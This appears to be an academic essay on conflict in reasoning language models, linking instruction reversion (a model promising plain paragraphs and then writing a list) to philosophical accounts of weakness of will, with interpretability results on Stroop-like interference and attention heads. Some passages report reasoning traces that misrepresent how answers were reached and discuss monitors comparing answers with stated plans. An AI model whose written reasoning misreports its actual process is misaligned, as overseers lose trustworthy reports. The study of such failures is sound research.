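# Synchronic and Diachronic Conflict in Reasoning Models, and Weakness of Will as Failed Resolution

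## How reasoning models write, and two ways to be in conflict

A language model is a program that continues a text. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length, in a reasoning trace, before it answers. Such a model can come into conflict with itself in two ways. Synchronic conflict occurs at one time, as when a user's instruction favours one next word and habits from training favour another. Diachronic conflict occurs across time, as when the model writes that it will do one thing and then does something else several hundred words later. Philosophers of action make a similar distinction for people. Someone may act against what she thinks best at that moment, or she may drop a plan she made the night before, and philosophers disagree about which of these should be called "weakness of will".

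### One token at a time

A model reads and writes tokens: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and line breaks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. One run of the network over the text so far is a forward pass. It ends in a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j)

where s_i is the score of token i. Suppose, to keep the sum short, that only two tokens could start a new line: the word "The", with a score of 4, and a hyphen, which would open a bulleted list, with a score of 1. The hyphen then has a probability of a little under 5%. The software around the network draws one token at random according to these probabilities (this is sampling), adds it to the text, and starts the next pass on the longer text. *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on compact ways to store long documents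 for a model, describes the same loop.

Small probabilities add up over a long answer. If a response has ten places where a list could begin, and the hyphen has that same chance at each, a list appears in about 38% of responses, even though prose is twenty times as likely at each place. Some systems always take the most probable token instead of drawing at random, and in those systems the hyphen in this example would never appear.

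A new pass does not begin from nothing. For each token it reads, the network computes at every layer a key and a value: roughly, a label by which later tokens can find this one, and the content they take from it when they do. Both go into a store, the key-value cache. The newest token also gets a query, and, in the account that *Decode-Branch Transformers* (2026) gives, this query attends to all the keys and values already in the store, while the new pair joins them. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) treats the store as the model's memory and puts one step of writing like this:

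(h_t, o_t) = f(h_(t−1), x_t), and then p(x_(t+1)) = softmax(g(o_t))

Here x_t is the newest token, h is the store before and after the network reads that token, o_t is the network's last internal result, and g converts that result into scores. The weights, the numbers fixed by training, don't change between passes, so any difference between the 10th pass and the 610th comes from the text and its stored values. Wu and Shomali (2026) add in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address* that the store is the only channel between positions in models of this design, and a later pass must either get the information it needs from the store or compute it again.

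A later pass does not always read the information available to it. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) gave models a rule (cancel an order only if its status is pending) and an order's status, then replaced the stored keys and values of the status alone. The decision did not change. On Llama-3.1-8B, the edit recovered effectively none (−0.028) of the change that a fresh reading would have produced, while recomputing everything after the status recovered all of it. The models had already computed the conclusion while reading and stored it in the values of later tokens, often punctuation and line breaks, and the decision relied on those values. When Li let a model reason in writing first, it reread the status field, and editing the status alone was enough to change the decision.

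Wu and Shomali found roughly the reverse problem. They told models which items were in which boxes, added a line such as "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B", and then hid every line but that one from the pass that had to answer. The unmodified models named the right item at most 6% of the time. Training only the part that reads the store, and leaving the store unchanged, raised this to 75 to 100%, so the store already held information that the unmodified models hardly ever retrieved. These two experiments used fairly small models and artificial tasks, though Li also tried methods based on the finding with models of up to 70 billion weights and on records of long conversations. Neither experiment involved a plan that a model had written for itself. Still, they are reason enough not to assume that the current pass is acting on a sentence just because it is in the text.

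### The reasoning trace

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates reasoning with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without a reasoning trace immediately answers "sugar cube" and then misreads each line of the riddle to fit. The reasoning model goes through the lines, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the bean.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described one way to produce this behaviour in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It prompted an early version, R1-Zero, to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, giving equal weight to correct answers and proper use of the tags. Accuracy on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and they came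 to include checks and changes of approach that nobody had taught the model directly. Neither reward depended on whether the model carried out the plans stated in its trace. The full R1 went through further stages, in which the reward for helpfulness also depended only on the final summary. Training of this kind favours traces that abandon a bad approach halfway, so departing from a stated plan is not in itself a malfunction.

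Altering a model's reasoning trace can greatly change its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), three models included a certain expected element in over 99% of their ordinary responses. Hints inserted into the trace cut that rate to below 15% in the Qwen models. The drop was smaller in DeepSeek-R1, which kept the element in about 26% or 44% of cases, depending on the kind of hint. But a trace that influences the answer may still be a poor record of how the model reached it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) classified 697 traces that ended in a wrong number, and in 434 of them the number could not have come from the visible reasoning. Some providers also show only a paraphrase of the real trace. A line in a trace is therefore evidence about behaviour and a possible cause of later behaviour, but it is not a reliable report of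 what the network computed.

### Trained defaults and a running example

A trained default is the response or method that training makes most likely when the model has no instruction to do something else. Bulleted lists are a familiar example. They probably come from how developers refine a model after its first training on large amounts of text. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to score answers as those people would, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

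Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked at 2,500 comparisons from a data set used to train reward models. When only one of the two answers had list formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The researchers also wrote pairs that differed mainly in format, such as a sentence naming three benefits of exercise and the same benefits as numbered points. Preference models picked the structured version of these pairs 89.5% of the time. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) had already found that human raters and GPT-4 both favoured lists and bold type. None of these results measure how often a finished model writes lists, so it is an inference, though a small one, that a reward favouring lists leads a model to produce them.

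The same kind of refinement teaches models to follow instructions, and an instruction can go against a default. In an invented example, a user asks how to prepare for a first winter of cycling to work and requests no bullet points. The model notes the request in its trace and writes, "I will answer in plain paragraphs." It collects advice about lights, tyres and gloves, closes the trace and starts the answer. Then, 600 tokens after the sentence about paragraphs, it begins a new line with a hyphen and gives the rest of the advice as a list.

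The sentence about paragraphs is a written plan. The list is a reversion: a return to the trained default after the model has registered an instruction, or written a plan, against it. The word leaves the cause open. (The instruction in this example governs the answer. Others govern the trace itself, and models break those too: *ReasonIF* (2025) reproduces an output in which DeepSeek-R1 ignored a word limit on its reasoning and still got the answer right.)

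Synchronic and diachronic conflict can each occur without the other. The instruction and the plan were both still in the model's input during the forward pass that produced the hyphen. If they pushed the hyphen's probability down while the effects of training pushed it up, that pass contained a synchronic conflict, a kind of interference that researchers can measure inside the network. But the prompt's influence may have faded over the 600 tokens, as experiments on long outputs suggest it can, so that nothing opposed the hyphen. The plan and the list conflict diachronically either way. Conversely, an answer might keep to paragraphs throughout even though the instruction and the default opposed each other at the start of every line.

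### Sam's wine and last night's plan

Philosophers call acting against one's better judgment akrasia, from the Greek for a lack of self-control, according to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The encyclopedia's entry *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives Donald Davidson's 1970 definition. A person acts akratically in doing b if she does b intentionally, believes that some other action a is open to her, and judges that, all things considered, it would be better to do a. Her "better judgment" is her judgment about which action is better, and it may be wrong.

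In a 1979 example from Michael Bratman, a man called Sam is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine, though he has to be up early with a clear head. A friend says that the reasons for abstaining seem stronger and asks how Sam can have thought it best to drink. Sam answers, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking."

Not everyone accepts that Sam is possible as described. R. M. Hare held that a person who is free to do a, but does b, shows that he did not judge a to be better. On Hare's view, a person who seems akratic either could not help himself or was using "ought" in inverted commas, to report what other people would say he ought to do. Davidson thought akrasia was real but accepted a narrower range of cases than Bratman did. Davidson's akratic drinker grants that the reasons taken together favour abstaining but does not conclude that abstaining is better, much as a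 detective may grant that the evidence points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that he is the murderer. Bratman replies that Sam has drawn the conclusion and is drinking anyway, and that nothing in the case suggests otherwise.

Hare's doubts apply fairly well to models. When a model writes "the user wants no bullet points" in its trace, it may only be reporting someone else's demand rather than giving its own judgment. A default might also be so strong that no instruction could change it, and then it would be more accurate to say that the model could not help following it.

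Sam's case is akrasia because he judges that he should abstain at the same time as he drinks. Someone else might decide on Monday night to run five miles on Tuesday evening, but by then she is tired, thinks an evening on the sofa would be better, and stays in. She acts against Monday's judgment but follows her current one, and *Weakness of Will* points out that conflict with an earlier judgment is a change of mind, not akrasia. Changing one's mind can be entirely proper; she might have broken her leg that morning. But if Monday's decision was meant to guard against tiredness, many people would say that her will was weak. Richard Holton agrees, and in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* he defines weakness of will as the unreasonable revision of a resolution in the face of the inclinations it was supposed to defeat.

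The model with the bullet points looks more like the runner than like Sam. It wrote "I will answer in plain paragraphs", which is a plan rather than a judgment that paragraphs are best, and it didn't repeat the plan near the list. A model would be closer to Sam if it wrote "a list would go against the request" and began a list on the next line. The match would still be loose, because Sam can judge and drink at the same time, while a model needs a dozen or so passes to write out a judgment, so two sentences in a trace are never simultaneous. A model's present judgment would have to be either something inside the pass that produces the list's first hyphen or recent text that this pass still draws on, and the same output can be classified differently depending on which reading is used.

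What does each kind of conflict amount to in a model? Is a clash across 600 tokens more than a series of conflicts within single passes? And can a reversion be weakness of will, or does weakness of will require something no model has, namely a resolution that it then revises?

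## Conflict within a single forward pass

A forward pass contains a synchronic conflict when two influences raise the probability of incompatible tokens, and removing either influence shifts the result towards the other's token. An instruction in the input and a contrary default in the weights, as in the cycling example, conflict only if they meet this condition. Two tokens are incompatible if they give different answers to the same question, or if one carries out an instruction and the other breaks it. Without this requirement the definition would be too broad, because all tokens compete for probability. Whatever raises "forest", for example, slightly lowers "woods", although either word might do.

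"Removing" a habit is harder, because nobody can take a single habit out of a network and leave the rest unchanged. Researchers either change the prompt so that the habit has nothing to act on, or alter numbers inside the network while it runs. Both methods require a replacement, and the size of the conflict they measure depends partly on which replacement they choose.

### How a score splits into parts

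A network of this design is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). Every position in the text has a running total, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. A head brings in material from earlier positions, using the keys and values described above, and the MLP works on what the position already holds. Both add their results to the running total. After the last layer, the network computes a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary by multiplying the total at the newest position by a fixed list of numbers for that token.

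Because everything enters by addition, the score is itself a sum. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, write the split in a form that amounts to this:

s_y = u_y · e + Σ_(l,h) u_y · a_(l,h) + Σ_l u_y · m_l

Here s_y is the score of token y and u_y is the fixed list for y. The newest token enters the first layer as e, head h in layer l adds a_(l,h), and the MLP in layer l adds m_l. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Each head's term can be split further by the positions its information came from, so researchers can add up the contributions from each instruction's words and compare the totals. Zeng and colleagues use an example in which the developer's system message requires English and the user requires French. In one failure, where the answer began with "Je", attention went mainly to the user's instruction,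 especially in the later layers.

For a conflict between two tokens, what matters is the difference between their scores. The softmax divides both by the same sum, so that sum cancels:

log P(a) − log P(b) = s_a − s_b

In the earlier example, "The" had a score of 4 and the hyphen a score of 1, so "The" led by 3. Suppose this lead is the sum of +5 from heads attending to the user's request, −3 from the MLPs, and +1 from everything else. (These numbers are invented.) Without the heads, the lead would be −2, and the hyphen's probability would rise from about 5% to 88%. Without the MLPs, the lead would be 6, and the hyphen's probability would fall below 1%. Because the heads and MLPs push in opposite directions, this pass contains a synchronic conflict, even though the output would be "The" about 19 times out of 20.

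In a real network, removing one part usually changes what other parts do, though the example assumes it doesn't. Later layers work on the running total that earlier layers have altered, so a head in layer 3 can affect the score through a head in layer 10. The formula counts only what each part adds directly, so finding out everything a part causes takes an experiment.

### "Doctor" defined as "forest"

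Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured conflict in a setting where it need not produce any mistakes. The prompt contains a glossary entry that defines "doctor" as "forest", and then asks for a word related to "doctor" according to that glossary. "Forest" is the target, the word that the instruction calls for. The distractor is "hospital", the familiar associate. Wang scores each prompt x with natural logarithms:

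S(x) = log P(target | x) − log P(distractor | x)

A neutral control replaces "doctor" in both places with a word that has few associations of its own, such as "class", and keeps "forest" and "hospital" as the two candidates. The interference is the lead that the target loses when the familiar word comes back:

Δ = (average S over the neutral controls) − (S in the conflict prompt)

In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model from Google, S averaged 16.64 over six neutral words and was 8.03 with "doctor", so Δ was 8.61. In odds, the target's lead over "hospital" fell from about 17 million to one to about 3,000 to one. Someone who read only the model's answers would almost never see "hospital" where "forest" should be, and would have no reason to suspect a conflict. (The odds compare these two words only. They are not the probability of "forest" against everything else the model might write.)

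The neutral control removes the familiar association. Another of Wang's prompts removes the definition and asks for a word related to "doctor". Wang measures prior strength by how far the distractor leads the target under this second prompt. For items where the distractor leads and Δ is positive, removing either influence moves the result in the direction the other favours, as the definition of synchronic conflict requires.

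Wang ran 176 redefinitions, each in four wordings, on 11 models with between one and nine billion weights. Mean interference was positive in all 11, from 1.31 in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B to 2.71 in Qwen2.5-7B. Those figures mean that the familiar word typically divided the target's odds by something between 4 and 15, so the "doctor" item is an extreme case. There were exceptions too. For antonyms in that same Gemma-2-9B model, the mean was −0.63, meaning that the target did slightly better with the familiar word than with a neutral one. The kind of redefinition made a large difference:

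| Redefinition | Example | Distractor | Mean Δ | Extra Δ per unit of prior strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "small" means "big" | "tiny" | 1.16 | 0.026 (not reliably above zero) |
| Arbitrary | "doctor" means "forest" | "hospital" | 3.97 | 0.202 |
| Other sense or named thing | "jaguar" means "car" | "animal" | 2.66 | 0.150 |
| Technical term | "thread" means "process" | "sewing" | 2.54 | 0.185 |

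The last column is the most relevant to trained defaults. Except with antonyms, the more strongly a model preferred the distractor with no definition present, the more the familiar word interfered with the target. Across all items, with word frequency, model size and several other factors held constant, each extra unit of prior strength was associated with 0.114 more units of interference. If a model simply added the weight of the definition to an association that kept its full strength, the slope should be near 1. Measurement noise would lower the slope somewhat, but one this small suggests that the definition cancels most of the familiar association, but not all of it. Larger models and instruction-tuned models showed less interference, other things equal.

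Wang then looked for places inside the network from which the lost lead could be restored. The method, activation patching, is to run the neutral prompt, save the internal values at chosen positions, and write them over the values at the same positions during a run of the conflict prompt. With M for the target's score minus the distractor's, the recovery is

R = (M_patched − M_conflict) / (M_neutral − M_conflict)

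so that 1 means the whole lead came back and 0 means none of it did. In five models of one to two billion weights, Wang patched the word being defined, the target word inside the definition, and the later word in the question. All three together gave an R between 0.92 and 1.06. The best pair of positions, at the same depth in the network, gave between 0.59 and 0.89.

Some of that recovery is expected because the two prompts have different words at two of the three positions, and overwriting those positions early in the network is close to swapping the words themselves. The third position, the target word inside the definition, is more informative because the word is the same in both prompts. When Wang kept the other two patches but took the values for this word from a different item, recovery fell in all 142 cases. In Gemma-2-2B, the original patch lowered the distractor's score by 3.72 and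 left the target's nearly unchanged. The mixed patch lowered the distractor's score by 6.02 but the target's by 8.04, so the target did worse relative to the distractor. Lowering the distractor's score therefore does not resolve the conflict in favour of the instruction if the target's score falls by as much or more.

These patching results cover only antonyms, the one group in which prior strength did not predict interference, so they can't explain why it predicts interference in the other groups. Wang took the replacement values from other items, which usually had a different target word too, so the drop may come from inserting the wrong word and not from breaking the link between the word and its definition.

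### Stroop and flanker tasks

Wang's design borrows from the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) recounts that people in the original experiment took 63.3 seconds to name the colours of 100 plain squares and 110.3 seconds when the items were colour words in clashing ink. Ink colour did not slow reading. Interference is small in children who can't yet read and grows as reading becomes automatic, so in this task reading is something like a person's trained default.

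In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models a text version of the Stroop task, with a written colour label in place of ink. The models were right 92.6% of the time when the word and label agreed and 55.5% when they conflicted, compared with 97.6% and 92.5% for people. On the conflicting items, the models answered with the word itself 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people.

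Much of the gap between models and people came from the smaller models. In the nine models with at least 27 billion weights, the clash raised the error rate by only 4.3 percentage points more than it did in people (interval −3.1 to 14.2), and only three of the nine exceeded the human figure. But nine models is a small sample, and Hou and colleagues found no reliable trend with size across the whole set.

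An error on a clashing item is also weaker evidence of conflict than it looks, because a model that mistook the task for reading the word would make the same errors with nothing in the pass opposing them. Hou and colleagues checked that most of the models scored above chance on items without a clash, but a model can pass that check by reading the word. So unlike Wang's experiment, which shows conflict with hardly any errors, this one may include errors that involved no conflict.

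The flanker task has the same difficulty. A typical version asks for one response if the middle letter of a string is X or C and another if it is B or V, so in "BBCBB" the outer letters call for the wrong response. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) found that six models were nearly perfect when the outer letters agreed with the middle one and about 40 to 60% accurate when they did not. Guessing between the two responses would give roughly the same accuracy, while following the outer letters would give a score near zero. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have had trouble with the idea of a centre. A better sign of conflict is that, even when the models responded correctly, the correct response had a lower probability on the clashing strings. In Hou and colleagues' version, which used arrows and other symbols,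 the clash added reliably more errors for models than for people only among the 18 models that did better than chance on strings without a clash.

Experiments with pictures are closer to the original task, and one of them directly removes a competing influence. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed colour words in coloured ink to CLIP, a network that scores how well captions fit an image and writes no text. When the word and ink colour differed, CLIP chose the right caption for the word 97.8% of the time and the right caption for the ink about 20% of the time. When the researchers scrambled the letters so that they no longer spelled a colour, CLIP chose the ink colour about 78% of the time. CLIP must therefore have had information about the ink, which the readable word had been outweighing.

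Telling a model to ignore the word does not necessarily help. Qwen2-VL-7B, which does write text, named the ink color correctly on 60% of clashing images when given a short prompt, but on only 31.1% when a longer prompt also told it to ignore the written word. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word may have drawn attention to it. They also tried nine other wordings, and accuracy across all of these prompts ranged from 24% to 97%. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites earlier experiments that found Stroop and flanker effects in many models of this sort, but the wide variation between prompts makes any single figure for the size of the effect hard to trust.

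### Heads that push in opposite directions

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to find the two sides of a conflict inside a network, though it is now mostly of historical interest. It studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and checked the results on the larger Pythia-6.9B. The prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which the model can complete by copying "Google" from the prompt or recalling "Apple" from training. GPT-2 small gave the copied word a higher probability than the recalled one in 96% of 10,000 such prompts.

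For each head, Ortu and colleagues computed how much it added to the score of the false answer minus the score of the true one. A handful of heads strongly favoured "Google". Two heads in the last layers accounted for about 70% of everything in the network that favoured "Apple". Unexpectedly, they attended to the word "Google" in the prompt and lowered its score, and did little to raise the score of "Apple". When the researchers multiplied these two heads' attention to that word by five, the true answer won 50% of the time instead of 4%. When they switched the two heads off, it won only 0.65% of the time. This is a clear synchronic conflict by the definition above, and in GPT-2 the true answer, which usually lost, depended heavily on two of the 144 heads.

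Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues were one of two groups that repeated the study in 2025. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, they found that only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts met the original condition that the model gives the true answer when nothing misleads it. After they filtered the prompts, the main results held in GPT-2 and Pythia. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, however, the computation was much less concentrated, and the most effective changes to one or two heads raised the share of true answers from 15% to 22%.

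The prompt's wording mattered about as much as the heads did. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated half-sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2's share of true answers rose from 5% to almost 50% with no change to the network. Many of the original prompts also concerned products such as the Honda Aviator, whose name includes the manufacturer. This casts doubt on an earlier finding that the network holds the true answer at the position of the product's name, since the answer was often written there.

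Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, also reproduced the competition, and then tested the two heads that favour "Apple" on prompts whose statement is true. Strengthening the heads made GPT-2 less likely to repeat the true statement, and with a tenfold increase the model gave the right word less than 70% of the time. The heads therefore suppress copying in general, not just the copying of falsehoods. They had seemed to favour facts because the copied word in the original prompts was always false. The roles of heads also depend on the subject matter. One head in Pythia favoured the copied word when the answer was a place and the remembered word when the answer was a language.

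A head's effect can also reverse when only the form of the misleading text changes. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, ranked the heads of the small model Gemma-2b by their effect when a one-sentence false claim in the prompt conflicted with the model's memory. They then tested the top four on prompts that backed the claim with a coherent paragraph, and two had the opposite effect. The effects of switching off several heads also did not simply add up. With the coherent paragraphs, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the three most helpful heads raised it to 0.24, but switching off the ten most helpful raised it only to 0.14. Their explanation is that a head's effect depends on what earlier layers have already added to the running total.

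Layers run in order, so the two candidates compete over several layers rather than at a single instant. The logit lens tracks them by taking the running total after an intermediate layer and converting it to scores as if it came from the last one, though it can mislead in the early layers. In GPT-2, Ortu and colleagues saw the copied word begin to pull ahead after the fifth of the 12 layers. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) applied the lens to 31 models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", and the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the layers. "Synchronic" therefore means only that the model emits no token during the conflict. Until it does, both influences bear on one choice that is still open, and the text contains nothing new for a later pass to read.

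### The objection that there is only one distribution

One may object that none of this is conflict. A forward pass ends in a single set of probabilities. If "The" has 95% and the hyphen 5%, that is no more a conflict than a coin weighted to land heads 19 times in 20. The two sides come from how we choose to split the lead into a sum. A lead of 3 can be written as 5 − 3 + 1, but also as 2 + 1, with no opposing term.

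The objection is right that the final probabilities can't reveal a conflict, because a pass in which a strong instruction narrowly outweighs a strong default can produce the same probabilities as one in which a mild preference meets no opposition. The two passes differ in how the output changes when a possible source of opposition is removed. In Wang's example, the target's lead of 8 rises to more than 16 when a neutral word replaces "doctor". Another prompt could easily produce a lead of 8 that stays at 8 after the same kind of change, and that pass would contain no conflict of this sort.

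The point about arithmetic is also partly right. Each term in the formula is the output of an actual part of the network, so the terms are not arbitrary, and changing two such parts in GPT-2 changed the answer in almost half the prompts. But the effects are not additive, so there is often no single correct figure for how strongly each side influences the result. We can be more confident about which way the result moves when one influence is removed than about how to divide the total between the influences.

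A subtler version of the objection treats the pass as reasoning under uncertainty. On this view the network starts with expectations from training (the prior), takes the prompt as evidence, and arrives at a compromise, as any sensible reasoner would. Weighing the prompt against the prior is sometimes right, as when a model reads that the capital of Poland is London and still answers "Warsaw". But a glossary stipulates what a word means, which leaves nothing to be uncertain about. Wang points out that a system that blended a stipulation with its prior, as if the stipulation were uncertain evidence, could show this kind of leftover interference. Wang's experiments do not show that the models work this way. Even if they do, the Bayesian description would explain the opposition without removing it, because the prior and the evidence would still favour different words, and taking away either one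 would still change the result.

The objection is weaker than it seems because "conflict" can mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that a pass contains opposed causal contributions, and the experiments support it well. Wang's substitutions, Teker and colleagues' scrambled letters, and the changes to GPT-2's heads all removed or altered an influence and moved the result in the predicted direction. This happened in quite different kinds of networks.

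A stronger claim is that the contributions come from separate processes, one that follows the prompt and another that carries the trained default. If so, each process should have its own components, which should keep their roles across prompts. GPT-2 seemed to fit this claim until Campregher and colleagues tested its heads on true statements. Li and colleagues' results count directly against the claim. So does a finding in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) that sharpening one head's attention, with the others left active, often made the network perform worse. Fouilhé and colleagues found no stable balance between memory and prompt even within a single model. In Qwen3-14B, rephrasing the question changed the remembered answer's win rate by up to 95 percentage points.

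*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It reports that a small set of heads in the upper layers resolves conflicts between an image and what a vision–language model has learned, with attention tending to favour the image and the MLPs tending to favour what the model learned. There may therefore be a rough division of labour between types of component. But this falls short of two processes that each always favour the same source, and the heads would still have to keep their roles in a different kind of conflict, which Gemma's heads did not.

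The strongest claim is that the model is a conflicted agent, as Sam is when he thinks it best to abstain and drinks anyway. Nothing measured within a single pass supports this. CLIP, which only matches captions to pictures, shows a large Stroop effect. Much simpler computational models from 1990 onwards also reproduce the effect, and according to *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (2025) they do it by adjusting the relative strength of two pathways. This kind of interference therefore doesn't require an agent. It would be more interesting if a model registered a conflict and responded to it. People do better on a clashing item when the previous item also clashed, and psychologists take this as a sign of how people use cognitive control. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* looks for the same pattern in models, but the pattern takes at least two items to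 show, so a single pass could not reveal it. Whether any of this could be weakness of will is a further question that depends on resolutions, which no score measures.

In the cycling example, the test is to remove the request and the plan and rerun the pass that produced the hyphen. If the hyphen's lead grows, the request and the plan were still reducing its lead, but not by enough to prevent the list. If the lead stays the same, they were not counteracting the list at that point, and the explanation must lie somewhere in the 600 tokens before the hyphen.

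## Conflict across many generated tokens

In a diachronic conflict, passes at one point in the text settle how a later part of the answer should go, and a later pass produces a token that doesn't fit. In the cycling example, the written plan ruled out a list, and the hyphen later started one. Considered alone, the plan is a sensible response to the request, and the hyphen is a sensible way to start a line of cycling advice.

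"Settle" has to mean more than "mention", because any long text may contain sentences that are inconsistent with each other. A model can write a story in which two characters disagree about bullet points without being in conflict itself. A written plan is different because plans usually affect what the model writes later. If we replaced "plain paragraphs" with "a bulleted list" in the plan and ran the model many times, the format of its answers should shift. That shift across runs could occur even if the plan had lost all its effect by the time this particular list began. Whether such a plan could also be a resolution is a separate question.

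### The argument that only single passes matter

One might think that diachronic conflict adds nothing to synchronic conflict, since a model only ever produces one token at a time. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A model does something only when a forward pass leads to a token.
2. Earlier text can affect that token only through what the pass reads from the text and the key-value cache.
3. So whatever opposes the token must oppose it within that pass.
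4. There is a conflict only where something opposes what the model does.
5. So a conflict over time is just a series of conflicts within single passes.

The claims about how models work are correct, but the argument uses "opposes" in two senses. A plan can oppose a list by lowering the hyphen's probability, which has to happen inside a pass. It can also oppose a list by being incompatible with it, as a promise to be home by six is incompatible with staying out until seven, even if the person has forgotten the promise. The step to single passes works only if opposing means lowering a probability, but the claim that every conflict needs opposition is plausible only if incompatibility counts too.

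The model can therefore keep or depart from its plan whether or not a pass contains a conflict, which gives four possible cases. The table shows them with invented probabilities for the pass that chooses the first token of a new line in the answer.

| | The model keeps the plan | The model breaks the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Request and default oppose each other in the pass** | The hyphen has a 5% chance and would have 88% without the request. The draw gives "The". | The chances are the same, but the draw gives the hyphen. |
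| **Nothing opposes the likely token** | "The" has a 99% chance, with or without the request and the plan. | The hyphen has a 99% chance, with or without the request and the plan. |

The confidently generated hyphen is the hard case for the reduction because the model wrote that it would do one thing and did another, even though no pass contains opposed influences. The model was confident both when it wrote the plan and when it began the list, and deleting the request and the plan from the input would have changed nothing.

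A defender of the reduction can reply that the conflict took place wherever the plan lost its influence. But influence can fade without a conflict. While the model collected advice about lights, tyres and gloves, it was choosing between words such as "front" and "rear", and those choices didn't affect the format of the answer. Even an answer with a list in it would be unlikely to open with a bullet point. Quite possibly, no pass before the hyphen offered a real choice between list and prose, however much the plan's influence had declined by then.

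The argument still supports a claim about causes. Two runs can't differ in diachronic conflict unless they differ somewhere in their passes or their text, and any remedy has to change what happens in some pass. But the clash still doesn't happen at a single moment, which matters in practice. A monitor that searched each pass for opposed influences would miss the hyphen the model wrote confidently, while one that compared the answer with the plan would catch it. Similarly, the runner who stays on the sofa on Tuesday can have dropped Monday's decision even if nothing is pulling her towards the door.

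### Small chances over many tokens

A model can also revert without any fading at all. Suppose that each token carries a 0.001 chance of a lapse, meaning a departure from the instruction. The chance of at least one lapse in n tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

which is about 86% for 2,000 tokens. Half of all runs would have lapsed by token 693. Nothing about the 693rd pass need differ from the first, because the number of draws is enough to explain the result.

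This is a rough idealisation. Most tokens offer no opportunity to start a list, the chance of a lapse varies from place to place, and one lapse may make another more likely. The formula also counts a run as failed even if the model corrects itself.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same simplification and then test it. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, told them at every turn which word to look up, and asked for a running total, so the models only had to carry out a plan they had been given. Answering without a reasoning trace, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error. At a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns.

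Accuracy fell partly because mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers added more wrong answers to the history, accuracy at turn 100 dropped further, even in models with over 200 billion parameters that were almost perfectly accurate when the history was corrected. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One explanation Sinha and colleagues offer is that the model no longer sees its reasoning from earlier turns and so works out each turn afresh. If that is right, the result may not apply to a single long answer, where the model can still see its earlier lapses. The mistakes were also wrong sums rather than returns to a trained default.

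Reasoning made the individual steps more reliable too. GPT-5, the best model in that 2025 comparison, could total 2,176 numbers in one turn with about 80% accuracy. By the simple formula, that is roughly one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps. The rate also depends on how demanding each step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter stayed accurate where the running total had failed. Its models wrote the counter out at every step and only had to add one. However, inserting blocks of other text disturbed the count far more than the rest of each step.

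Lists have a further feature: once one has begun, the next line is likely to start with a hyphen too. A two-state chain allows for this. Let a be the chance per token of moving from the plan to the default, and b the chance of moving back. If D_t is the share of runs in the default at token t, then

D_(t+1) = D_t + a(1 − D_t) − bD_t

and the share stops changing when it reaches a/(a + b). With a = 0.001 and b = 0.004, it settles at 20%. About 86% of runs would still leave the plan at least once in 2,000 tokens, but late in the text only a fifth would be away from it at any given point. If a lapse fed on itself more strongly, so that returning was ten times less likely (b = 0.0004), the long-run share would be 71%, although models following the plan would lapse no more often than before. A benchmark that counts responses with any lapse and one that measures how much of the text departs from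 the instruction could therefore give very different impressions of the same model.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift in conversations behaves in roughly this way, and settles at a level instead of growing without limit. At each turn they measured how far a model's next-token probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1, their reference, and fitted the change from one turn to the next with a straight line:

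change in D = c − kD

The chain above has the same form, with c = a and k = a + b. The line predicts no further change when divergence reaches c/k, which was 20.4 on their scale for Llama 3.1 8B. I would not put much weight on the fit, because numbers that merely fluctuate around a fixed average also give a positive k. An unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. In their more realistic task, divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band from early turns to late ones, so much of it may be a constant difference between two models rather than drift.

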